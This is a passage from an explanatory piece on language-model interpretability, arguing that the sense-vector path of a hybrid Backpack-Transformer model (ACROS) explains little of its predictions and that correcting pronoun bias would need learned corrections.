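The second part divides exactly among the senses, as in a Backpack, so an engineer can calculate how changing any sense vector will affect the next token. But almost all of the prediction comes from the first part, which is the output of an ordinary Transformer and doesn't divide this way.

Suppose the base model prefers "he" after "The CEO believes that". The preference is in $B_i$, so the sense vectors of "CEO" need not contain it, and removing all of them might barely change the odds. Removing a sense changes the logits five times as much as boosting it by a factor of 1.2 does, and in the opposite direction. Even for the best senses in the steering experiment, removal would therefore lower the substitutes' probability by only about 0.8%. By comparison, removing one sense of each profession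 noun in the Backpack of Hewitt and colleagues cut the average pronoun ratio by about a third.

An engineer could still use the added path to insert corrections. Hewitt and his colleagues did something similar in 2024 by adding an edited Backpack's corrections to GPT-J's predictions. ACROS would make this simpler, since it needs no second trunk and uses the base model's tokens. But the corrections would have to be learned from training examples, because the senses don't reveal where the base model's bias comes from. The same correction could also be too weak in one sentence and too strong in another, because its strength would depend on the sense weights, while the bias depends on whatever the base model computes. Cruz and Aji tested only the scaling of existing senses, not learned corrections.
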